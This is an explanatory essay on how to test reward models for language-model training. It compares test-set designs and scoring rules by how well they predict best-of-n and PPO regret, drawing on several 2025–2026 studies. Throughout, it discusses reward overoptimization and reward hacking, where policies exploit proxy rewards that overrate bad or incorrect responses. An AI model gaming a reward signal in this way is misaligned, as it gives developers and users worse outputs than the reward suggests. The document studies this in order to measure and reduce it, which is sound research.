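RewardBench's pairs look much worse in a study of public reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs on mathematics, where a response is right or wrong, so nobody has to guess what people prefer. Of the 14 models it used, nine score a whole solution and five are process reward models, which score each step.

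They judged a design by how well its scores track overoptimization. For each reward model, they sampled 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems from a policy, then simulated best-of-n for increasing n. They fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, once to the true reward and once to the proxy reward. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve:

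$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f$ is the curve for the true reward, $g$ the curve for the proxy reward, and $k$ the furthest distance from the base policy. A $\gamma$ of 0 means that the two rewards rise together. The true reward is either the correctness of the answer or the score of the reward model that did best in best-of-64 sampling. Like the capture index of Wang and colleagues, $\gamma$ requires no policy trained on the true reward, so it isn't a regret.

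Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it from fewer scores. The table gives the share of the variance in $\gamma$ that accuracy explains (r²), with correctness as the true reward and a Mistral model trained for maths as the policy.

| Correct solution | Incorrect solution | r² with γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | GPT-4 before RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
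| Human | One of about a dozen models, at random | 0.25 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One of about a dozen models, at random | 0.82 |

Accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs predicts almost nothing about policy regret in this setup. The correct solutions, written by humans, average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the incorrect ones, written by GPT-4, are wordy. A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution by style, without checking the maths. Rewriting the human solutions step by step nearly doubles their average length, to 407 tokens, and removes much of the difference in style. A reward model that favours short answers then loses its advantage. For example, the accuracy of one small OpenAssistant model fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when only the correct solutions changed.

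Results for two other reward models show how misleading the original pairs can be. ArmoRM scored 98.7% on them and ReasonEval-7B scored 14.8%, but in best-of-64 sampling from the Mistral policy, they picked a correct answer on 37.8% and 37.0% of problems, respectively. On the pairs in the table's last row, their accuracies were 67.5% and 60.9%, a gap much closer to the one in best-of-64 sampling.

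Kim and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected responses should differ as little as possible apart from correctness. They also recommend taking responses from many models. When the rewritten human solutions were the correct ones, taking the incorrect solutions from a single model gave an r² between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the model. A random mixture gave 0.82, and a second random draw gave almost the same figure. With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the mixture's advantage over RewardBench's pairs is reliable, but its advantage over the best single model may not be.

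RewardBench's pairs probably did best for Wen and colleagues because the gold reward that labelled them shared a pretrained model and most of its training data with the proxies. If the gold reward scored short answers higher, the proxies probably did too, so style gave no proxy much of an advantage over the others. Public reward models differ a great deal in how they score style. The comparison between the two studies is not exact, because Kim and colleagues looked only at maths and Wen and colleagues at the whole benchmark, but a developer's candidates are more like the 14 public models than like Wen and colleagues' proxies.

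### How good the two responses are

Wen and colleagues suspected that the quality of the responses matters more than their source. They collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins of neighbouring ranks. They then built each test set by taking the chosen responses from one bin and the rejected responses from another. For every combination of bins, they drew 64 test sets and averaged the correlations between accuracy and regret.

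Accuracy predicted regret for best-of-n better when the chosen responses came from the middle ranks and the rejected ones from lower ranks. It predicted regret for PPO better when the chosen responses came from the high ranks and the rejected ones from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly each method optimises. PPO pushes the policy towards responses that rank high under the gold reward, so agreement about good responses becomes critical.

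Two invented proxies show how this works. One reverses the order of the best half of the base policy's responses, and the other reverses the worst half. Each misorders a quarter of all pairs, so each is 75% accurate. The table gives the win rate of best-of-n against the base policy.

| n | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
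| 4 | 65.6% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With two samples, the two proxies are equally good. With 16 samples, at least one almost always comes from the best half, so a proxy's performance depends almost entirely on how it orders that half. Test pairs drawn only from the best half would give the two proxies accuracies of 0% and 100%, and pairs drawn only from the worst half would reverse these accuracies.

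Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty $\beta$. Let $g(u)$ be the gold percentile of the response at proxy percentile $u$, with both percentiles running from 0 to 1. Assuming a one-to-one match between the two, the average gold percentile of the optimised policy is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

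The exponential gives the most weight to the responses with the highest proxy scores. The top tenth has 15% of the total weight at $\beta$ = 1, 63% at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 86% at $\beta$ = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues find that if a proxy orders the top 10% correctly but misgrades the rest, its win rate quickly approaches the best possible as optimisation gets stronger. If the proxy is wrong about the top, its win rate looks acceptable at first and then collapses.

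They also have some experimental support. They trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, and had GPT-4.1 refine each rubric by comparing two responses. Rubrics refined on two responses from a strong model produced better policies than rubrics refined on two from a weaker model. The better policies' win rate against a fixed opponent was 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on all four sets of prompts. These gains are small, and they concern how to build a reward rather than how to test one.

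The same reasoning doesn't fully explain the best-of-n result. Under the normal-noise model, a proxy with 80% accuracy selecting from 1,280 samples returns a response about 2.7 standard deviations above the average gold reward, which is in the top 0.4%. Middle-ranked responses should therefore hardly ever win. Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests another reason why pairs of middle and low responses could be useful. Its weights depend on a response's percentile under the proxy, not under the gold reward, so a bad response that the proxy ranks at the top does a lot of harm. Proxy A makes this mistake. It would misrank every pair of a middle response and one of the worst 5%, but correctly rank every pair of a high response and a middle one.

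Two papers on problems with checkable answers find the same danger at the top of the score range. Suppose a proxy gives correct answers an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. It prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one 73% of the time, but its very highest scores increasingly go to incorrect answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the n at which the best-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one:

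$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those for incorrect ones. In this example it is about 260. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, when incorrect answers have the heavier tail, best-of-n ends up returning them nearly always as n grows.

A second proxy with a standard deviation of 1.16 for both kinds of answer would also be right 73% of the time, but optimizing against it would never make the gold reward peak and then fall. Random pairs can't distinguish the two proxies, but pairs of responses that each proxy scores very highly could, and a developer can find those without a gold reward. Each proxy would then have its own test set, however, so their accuracies would no longer be directly comparable.

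### How many responses per prompt

Developers can enlarge a test set by adding prompts or by adding responses to existing prompts. When Wen and colleagues kept the same prompts but went from two responses per prompt to five, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The spread across the 64 test sets changed more, falling from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-n and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO. This makes the correlation more reliable for a developer, who builds only one test set.

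The figures for two responses are close to those for the policy's own responses in the earlier table, so the responses here probably come from the policy too. If so, the policy's responses do much worse than the original RewardBench pairs for best-of-n even with ten pairs per prompt, so having too few pairs can't be the main reason.

Five responses per prompt also make a test set two and a half times as large as two do, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of responses fixed. Adding responses was still generally better than adding prompts, for both best-of-n and PPO. As the test set grew, the advantage shrank and the correlation leveled off. More responses also helped when the policy was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

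Much of the advantage comes from having more pairs. Five responses can form ten pairs, while two can form only one. With 5,000 responses in total, two per prompt give 2,500 pairs on 2,500 prompts, while five per prompt give 10,000 pairs on 1,000 prompts. The 10,000 pairs don't provide four times as much information, because pairs from the same prompt share responses. If a proxy badly overrates one weak response, that single error can make it misrank up to four of the prompt's ten pairs.

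However, human judgments cost more than generated responses, so Wen and colleagues also fixed the annotation budget, counted in comparisons. They simulated an annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gold rewards divided by a noise parameter of 0.5. A sorting algorithm then ranked the responses to each prompt using one noisy comparison at a time.

Ranking two responses takes one comparison. Ranking five takes at least seven in the worst case, because five responses have 120 possible orders and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64. Wen and colleagues don't name their sorting algorithm, so theirs may need a few more comparisons. The table uses the smallest number of comparisons that always suffices.

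| Responses per prompt | Pairs | Comparisons | Pairs per response | Pairs per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Going from two responses per prompt to five quadruples the pairs per response but adds only about 40% to the pairs per comparison. A total of 7,000 comparisons is enough for 7,000 prompts with two responses each, or for 1,000 prompts with five. The second option yields 10,000 pairs but covers a seventh as many prompts. Because the algorithm infers some of the order instead of comparing every pair, one wrong comparison can also put a response several ranks too low and so reverse several pairs.

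The results fit this arithmetic. For best-of-n, more responses per prompt still helped at the same budget, but when the budget was small, the benefit soon faded as the number of responses grew. For PPO, more responses per prompt brought no significant benefit. Wen and colleagues don't explain why the two methods differ.

The result also depends on how noisy the labels are. With a noise parameter of 0.5, the simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 73% of the time when the gold rewards differ by 0.5, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.1. The reward models' training penalised large scores, so many differences may be small and the annotator may be less reliable than a careful person. Ranking five responses would be more worthwhile with more accurate labels.

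In maths, a program can check each answer separately, so six checks on three correct and three incorrect solutions give nine reliably labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues compared one correct solution with one, three and nine incorrect ones from random models, and r² with $\gamma$ rose from 0.82 to 0.92 and then 0.94. But they also changed the scoring, giving a reward model credit only if it ranked the correct solution above all the others. When they averaged over the nine separate pairs instead, r² was 0.85, so most of the gain came from the stricter rule.

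Extra responses also have to differ from one another. r² was 0.21 when the three incorrect solutions were the same GPT-4o answer in three styles, and 0.92 when they came from random models.

### Tuning a test to overoptimization

Kim and colleagues warn against simply keeping whichever design tracks $\gamma$ most closely. In their results, designs that predicted $\gamma$ better also tended to predict PPO performance better, but only up to a point. A design with an r² of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ had an r² of 0.74 with PPO performance, while the designs that best predicted PPO performance exceeded 0.83. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to the benchmark, and they recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal.

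The decline in r² from 0.83 to 0.74 is weak evidence. They could run PPO on the Mistral policy with only ten of the reward models. The trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems, and each result has a standard error of about two percentage points. With ten reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93, which easily includes 0.83.

A better reason for caution is that $\gamma$, like squared error, depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, which has no effect on best-of-n or its regret. Kim and colleagues also measured $\gamma$ with best-of-n and on the same 500 problems as the test designs, so a test tuned to $\gamma$ could overfit to that method and those problems.

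They also tested their recommendations outside maths, on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16. On code, using three good and three bad responses from various models predicted results better than RewardBench did, and better than RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of one model's answers. On safety, the Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation. With only nine reward models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 includes zero, so the safety result is encouraging but far from settled.

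## Choosing the score computed from the responses

A reward model that ranks five responses to a prompt, rather than two, can get part of the order right, so a researcher has to decide how much each mistake should count. Wen and colleagues compared nine scores for this purpose, and Shang and colleagues derived another from a theory of which mistakes matter in training.

### Four scores on the same five responses

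Here are invented gold rewards and proxy scores for five responses to one prompt.

| Response | Gold reward | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| E | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The proxy's order is B, A, D, C, E. It gets two of the ten pairs wrong (A and B, C and D), so its accuracy over all pairs is 80%.

Kendall's τ is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, τ equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

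The best-of-5 gain is an NDR for this one prompt. It takes the gold rewards of the response the proxy scores highest and of the best response, subtracts the average gold reward of the five (0.5) from each, and divides the first result by the second. The proxy scores B highest, so the gain is (1.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.33.

Chatterjee's ξ, a rank correlation from 2020, measures how much the proxy's ranking jumps around as the gold reward rises:

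$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2 - 1},$$

where $R_i$ is the proxy's rank for the response with the $i$-th lowest gold reward. From E up to A, the proxy's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The jumps add up to 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7, so ξ = 1 − 21/24 = 0.125.

The four scores differ more clearly when other proxies rank the same responses:

| Proxy's order, best to worst | Accuracy | τ | Best-of-5 gain | ξ |
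| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D E | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| A B E C D | 80% | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| B A D C E | 80% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| E A B C D | 60% | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.125 |
| E D C B A | 0% | −1.0 | −1.00 | 0.500 |

With five responses, the maximum ξ is 0.5, and a perfect order and its exact reverse both get that score. Chatterjee designed ξ to detect any dependence between two quantities, whether one rises or falls with the other. Ignoring the direction does little harm among reward models that mostly rank responses correctly. But one small OpenAssistant model in Kim and colleagues' tests ranked about four in five maths pairs the wrong way round, and ξ could rate such a model highly.

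### How well the scores predict regret

Wen and colleagues averaged each score over the test prompts and correlated the result with the NDR. The table gives the average Spearman correlation and its spread across 64 test sets with newly sampled responses.

| Score | What it measures | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, one pair | Whether a single pair is in the right order | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
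| Accuracy, all pairs | Share of the ten pairs in the right order | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's τ | Correct pairs minus wrong pairs, as a share | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman correlation | Agreement between the two rankings | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation | Agreement between the rewards themselves | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | How smoothly the proxy's rank follows the gold reward | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
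| Best-of-5 gain | Gold reward gained by taking the proxy's favourite | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Reciprocal rank | One divided by the gold rank of the proxy's favourite | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| NDCG, from search engine evaluation | Gold ranks, with most weight on the proxy's top choices | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Calibration error | Gap between the proxy's confidence and its accuracy | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

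ξ has the highest correlation for both methods. Its lead over accuracy on one pair is 0.042 for best-of-n and 0.046 for PPO, which is about as large as the spread of one-pair accuracy alone. If one developer built a test set and used ξ, and another built one and used accuracy on single pairs, the first would have the more predictive test about 80% of the time. (This assumes that the correlations vary independently and roughly normally.) The averages over 64 test sets are much more precise, so ξ probably is slightly better for these ten reward models. The spread gives no indication of whether it would stay ahead with ten others.

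About half of ξ's lead comes from using five responses instead of two. Accuracy over all ten pairs also uses five responses, and ξ leads it by only 0.021 and 0.017.

Even that remainder may mean little. Without ties, τ is accuracy on another scale, so the two should rank the reward models identically and correlate equally with regret. In the table, their correlations differ by 0.009 and 0.015, although Wen and colleagues describe ties as rare. ξ is ahead of τ by only 0.012 and 0.002. It also falls behind τ under best-of-n when the aim is to pick the single best proxy, where the mean reciprocal rank of the picked proxy's policy is 0.649 with ξ and 0.667 with τ.

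More surprisingly, the best-of-5 gain predicts the NDR at n = 1,280 hardly any better than accuracy does, even though it repeats the best-of-n experiment on a small scale and accuracy ignores the size of the rewards. Selection from five responses may be too poor a guide to selection from 1,280. Averaging a ratio over prompts also gives some prompts far too much weight. The gain on one prompt can't exceed 1, but it falls to −4 when four responses are equally good and the proxy picks a worse fifth.

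Apart from calibration error, all the scores computed from five responses fall between 0.650 and 0.688. The original RewardBench pairs with plain accuracy reached 0.753 under best-of-n, so the choice of responses mattered more in that setting than the choice of formula. The formula might matter more among public reward models, which differ in more than label noise.

### Scores that use the size of the rewards

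Calibration error measures how far a reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. A calibrated reward model is right on 80% of the pairs for which its scores imply a probability of 80% under the Bradley-Terry formula. Wen and colleagues sorted pairs into bins by score gap, computed the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences. The result barely predicted policy regret, and its small spread rules out unlucky sampling of responses as the reason.

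Calibration error can favour the worse reward model. Suppose one proxy scores the two responses in every pair 0.2 apart, which implies 55% confidence, and is right 55% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. A second proxy scores them 4.6 apart, which implies 99% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 9 points, but it is far better to optimise against. Calibration error also depends on the scale of the scores, as squared error does.

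Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, argue that average rewards hide disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which have a larger effect on training. They put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and compare the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when the distributions are identical. In their PPO runs with small Pythia models, they computed it on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence, even after they had retrained the proxy on the policy's newer responses.

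This statistic can reveal that a proxy's scores have drifted, but it seems a poor choice for ranking reward models before training. A proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would have no discrepancy. The statistic also requires numerical gold rewards, and Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts regret.

### Errors that training ignores

All the ranking scores count every disagreement with the gold reward as an error. Shang and colleagues prove that under policy gradient training, some disagreements have almost no effect and others help. They study a simplified setting with one prompt and a finite list of responses. Each response has fixed features, and the policy's logit for it (which softmax turns into a probability) is a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts the weights in very small steps along the exact gradient, with no sampling noise.

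If the responses have no features in common, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r_{\text{proxy}}(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. Both factors lead to a type of error that Shang and colleagues call benign.

The second factor is negative for any response that scores below the average $V$, so training lowers that response's probability whether the proxy has underrated it slightly or badly. Exact gradient steps never lower $V$, so a response that starts below the average stays below it. An error that leaves a response below the average is therefore usually harmless, unless that response is the best one available. The argument can also fail when responses share features, because a low-scoring response becomes more likely if it closely resembles high-scoring ones.

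The first factor makes the push tiny for responses the policy rarely produces. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about sufficiently rare responses, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the gold reward. How rare they must be depends on how long training lasts. Suppose the features have length 1 and the proxy's errors are at most 1 point. Then the two policies are guaranteed to stay within one percentage point of each other for one unit of training time if the misjudged responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion.

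So "benign" applies only to limited training. Overoptimization often comes from responses that were rare at the start of training, and this result doesn't rule it out in a long run.

### Why underrating a mediocre response can help

In Shang and colleagues' example, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the policy initially gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time and each bad one 15% of the time, so its average gold reward starts at 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

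The proxy agrees with the gold reward except that it gives the mediocre response −1, so the average proxy reward is −0.90. The formula gives these initial changes in the logits:

| Response | Starting probability | Trained on the gold reward | Trained on the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 5% | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −0.150 | −0.015 |

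Under the gold reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces the mediocre response ten times as often. A response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.135 here. The best response's logit rises more slowly than that, so the response becomes less likely at first, even though the policy is trained on the true reward.

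The policy soon gives the mediocre response most of the time and almost stops improving. With 98% of the probability on the mediocre response, 1% on the best and 1% on the bad ones, the best response's logit rises at a rate of only 0.002. Under the proxy, only the best response scores above the average, so it gains probability from the start.

This differs from the slow training caused by low reward variance. The policy trains faster under the proxy than under the gold reward, even though the initial reward variance is only 0.19 under the proxy and 0.82 under the gold reward. In Shang and colleagues' plots, the proxy's advantage grew as they lowered the best response's starting probability from 15% to 5%. They found similar trends when they used sampled gradients instead of exact ones.

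Their theorem shows that the extra time needed with the gold reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response, with starting probability $p$, is rare enough. The time needed to get close to the best possible reward is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the gold reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the proxy. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly, less than tripling when $p$ becomes a million times smaller. So the theorem guarantees a long delay, but not that training with the gold reward takes many times as long as with the proxy, although it may. The theorem also requires the bad responses to start with a total probability between 4% and 8%, whereas in the example they start with 45%.

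The same mechanism works in reverse when the proxy overrates a common bad response. If the gold reward gives that response −1 and the proxy gives it 0.8, the policy gets stuck on it for just as long. This differs from the usual kind of reward hacking because the proxy still ranks the best response first.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only the easy one with the half-point reward, but could learn both with the stricter reward. However, in about half of the runs with the stricter reward in this setting, the policy learned neither. With some other pairs of unequal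 difficulty, the half-point reward worked well.

How often it helps to underrate a mediocre response probably depends on how similar mediocre and excellent responses are. If they share features, raising the probability of the mediocre response also raises that of the excellent one, and Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre response then need not hinder learning. When the two are extremely similar, the policy may even need a decent reward for the mediocre response to reach the best one. Fair and excellent answers to the same question often have much in common, so beneficial errors may be rarer in language models than in the example.

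### Harm-aware accuracy

A developer without the gold reward can't tell whether a particular error is beneficial, but can check whether a response scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues build harm-aware accuracy on this. It counts a test example as correct if

$$\max_k r_{\text{proxy}}(y_k^-) < \max\bigl\{r_{\text{proxy}}(y^+),\, \bar V\bigr\},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, the $y_k^-$ are the dispreferred ones, and $\bar V$ is the policy's average proxy reward on that prompt, estimated from ten samples. A wrong ranking therefore counts as correct when every dispreferred response scores below the policy's average. Training should push those responses down anyway.

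| Prompt | Score of preferred response | Score of dispreferred response | Policy's average score | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | wrong | correct |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | correct | correct |

This invented proxy has an accuracy of 50% and a harm-aware accuracy of 75%. It gives the test responses to prompt 2 the same scores as those to prompt 3, but the dispreferred response scores above the policy's average only on prompt 3, so training would reinforce it only there.

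On prompt 2, the preferred response also scores below the average, so training makes it less likely too. That is fine if the response is mediocre but a loss if it is excellent, and harm-aware accuracy counts both cases as correct. The rule also favors a proxy that overrates the policy's own style, because a higher average makes the rule count more errors as correct.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each example by how probable its responses are under the policy, so that errors on rare responses count less. For each score, the table gives the Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward across their 13 public reward models, and the selection regret from picking the top-scoring model. Both are calculated from the gains and scores listed in their appendix.

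| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware | Harm-aware, weighted | Selection regret, accuracy | Selection regret, harm-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 0.33 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.12 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improved the correlation for the two Llama policies and barely changed it for the other two. For Qwen, it changed the scores of only three reward models, and by at most two examples out of 500. The Qwen policy is a pretrained model without instruction tuning, so its own responses probably score so low that hardly any test response falls below their average. Shang and colleagues report that even the best variant's correlations stayed below 0.4 in this comparison.

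The drop in selection regret to zero is weak evidence because it depends on very small leads. The winning reward model beat the one that accuracy had picked by two examples out of 500 for the larger Llama policy and by four for the smaller one. For OLMo, a lead of one example made the choice worse. The better correlation for the smaller Llama policy also depends heavily on one reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, which came last on accuracy but joint fourth on harm-aware accuracy and produced the third-largest gain. InternLM2-1.8B, which made that policy collapse, still came joint eighth of 13.

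Weighting by probability raised the correlation for OLMo, lowered it for two other policies and left the fourth almost unchanged. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on improbable responses aren't a main reason for accuracy's weak correlation. Their weights may differ too little between responses to test this. They use the average probability per token, because the probability of a whole response is extremely small and penalises longer responses. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the policy produces the first nearly 7 quadrillion times as often, but its weight is only 20% higher.

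### A different gold reward

The limit of 0.4 on the correlations is at least partly specific to ArmoRM as the gold reward. For the smaller Llama policy, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.76 for accuracy and from about 0.4 to 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, according to the figures in Shang and colleagues' appendix. Harm-aware accuracy has the higher correlation under both gold rewards.

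Shared origins probably explain some of the increase. Five of the 13 candidates belong to the same Skywork series as the new gold reward, and those five produced the five largest gains. Among the other eight reward models, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.67, still well above the ArmoRM results, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate. In this comparison, changing the gold reward affected the correlation more than changing the score did.

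### One score per policy

Harm-aware accuracy takes little compute to measure. Ten samples for each of 500 prompts make 5,000 responses, and every candidate reward model can score the same set. A single training run in Shang and colleagues' main experiment generated about 78,000 responses.

The larger drawback is that a reward model no longer has a single score. RM-Gemma-2B has an accuracy of 77.8% on the training prompts whatever the policy, but its harm-aware accuracy is 87.8% for the larger Llama policy, 86.4% for the smaller one, 81.4% for OLMo and 77.8% for Qwen. It ranks joint fourth for the smaller Llama policy and last for Qwen, so no single leaderboard could give the right order for both. Shang and colleagues consider this dependence on the policy desirable because a reward model's effect differs between policies.

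A benchmark could still help by publishing each reward model's raw scores for the test responses. Developers would then only have to sample from their own policy and score those samples with the reward models on their shortlist.
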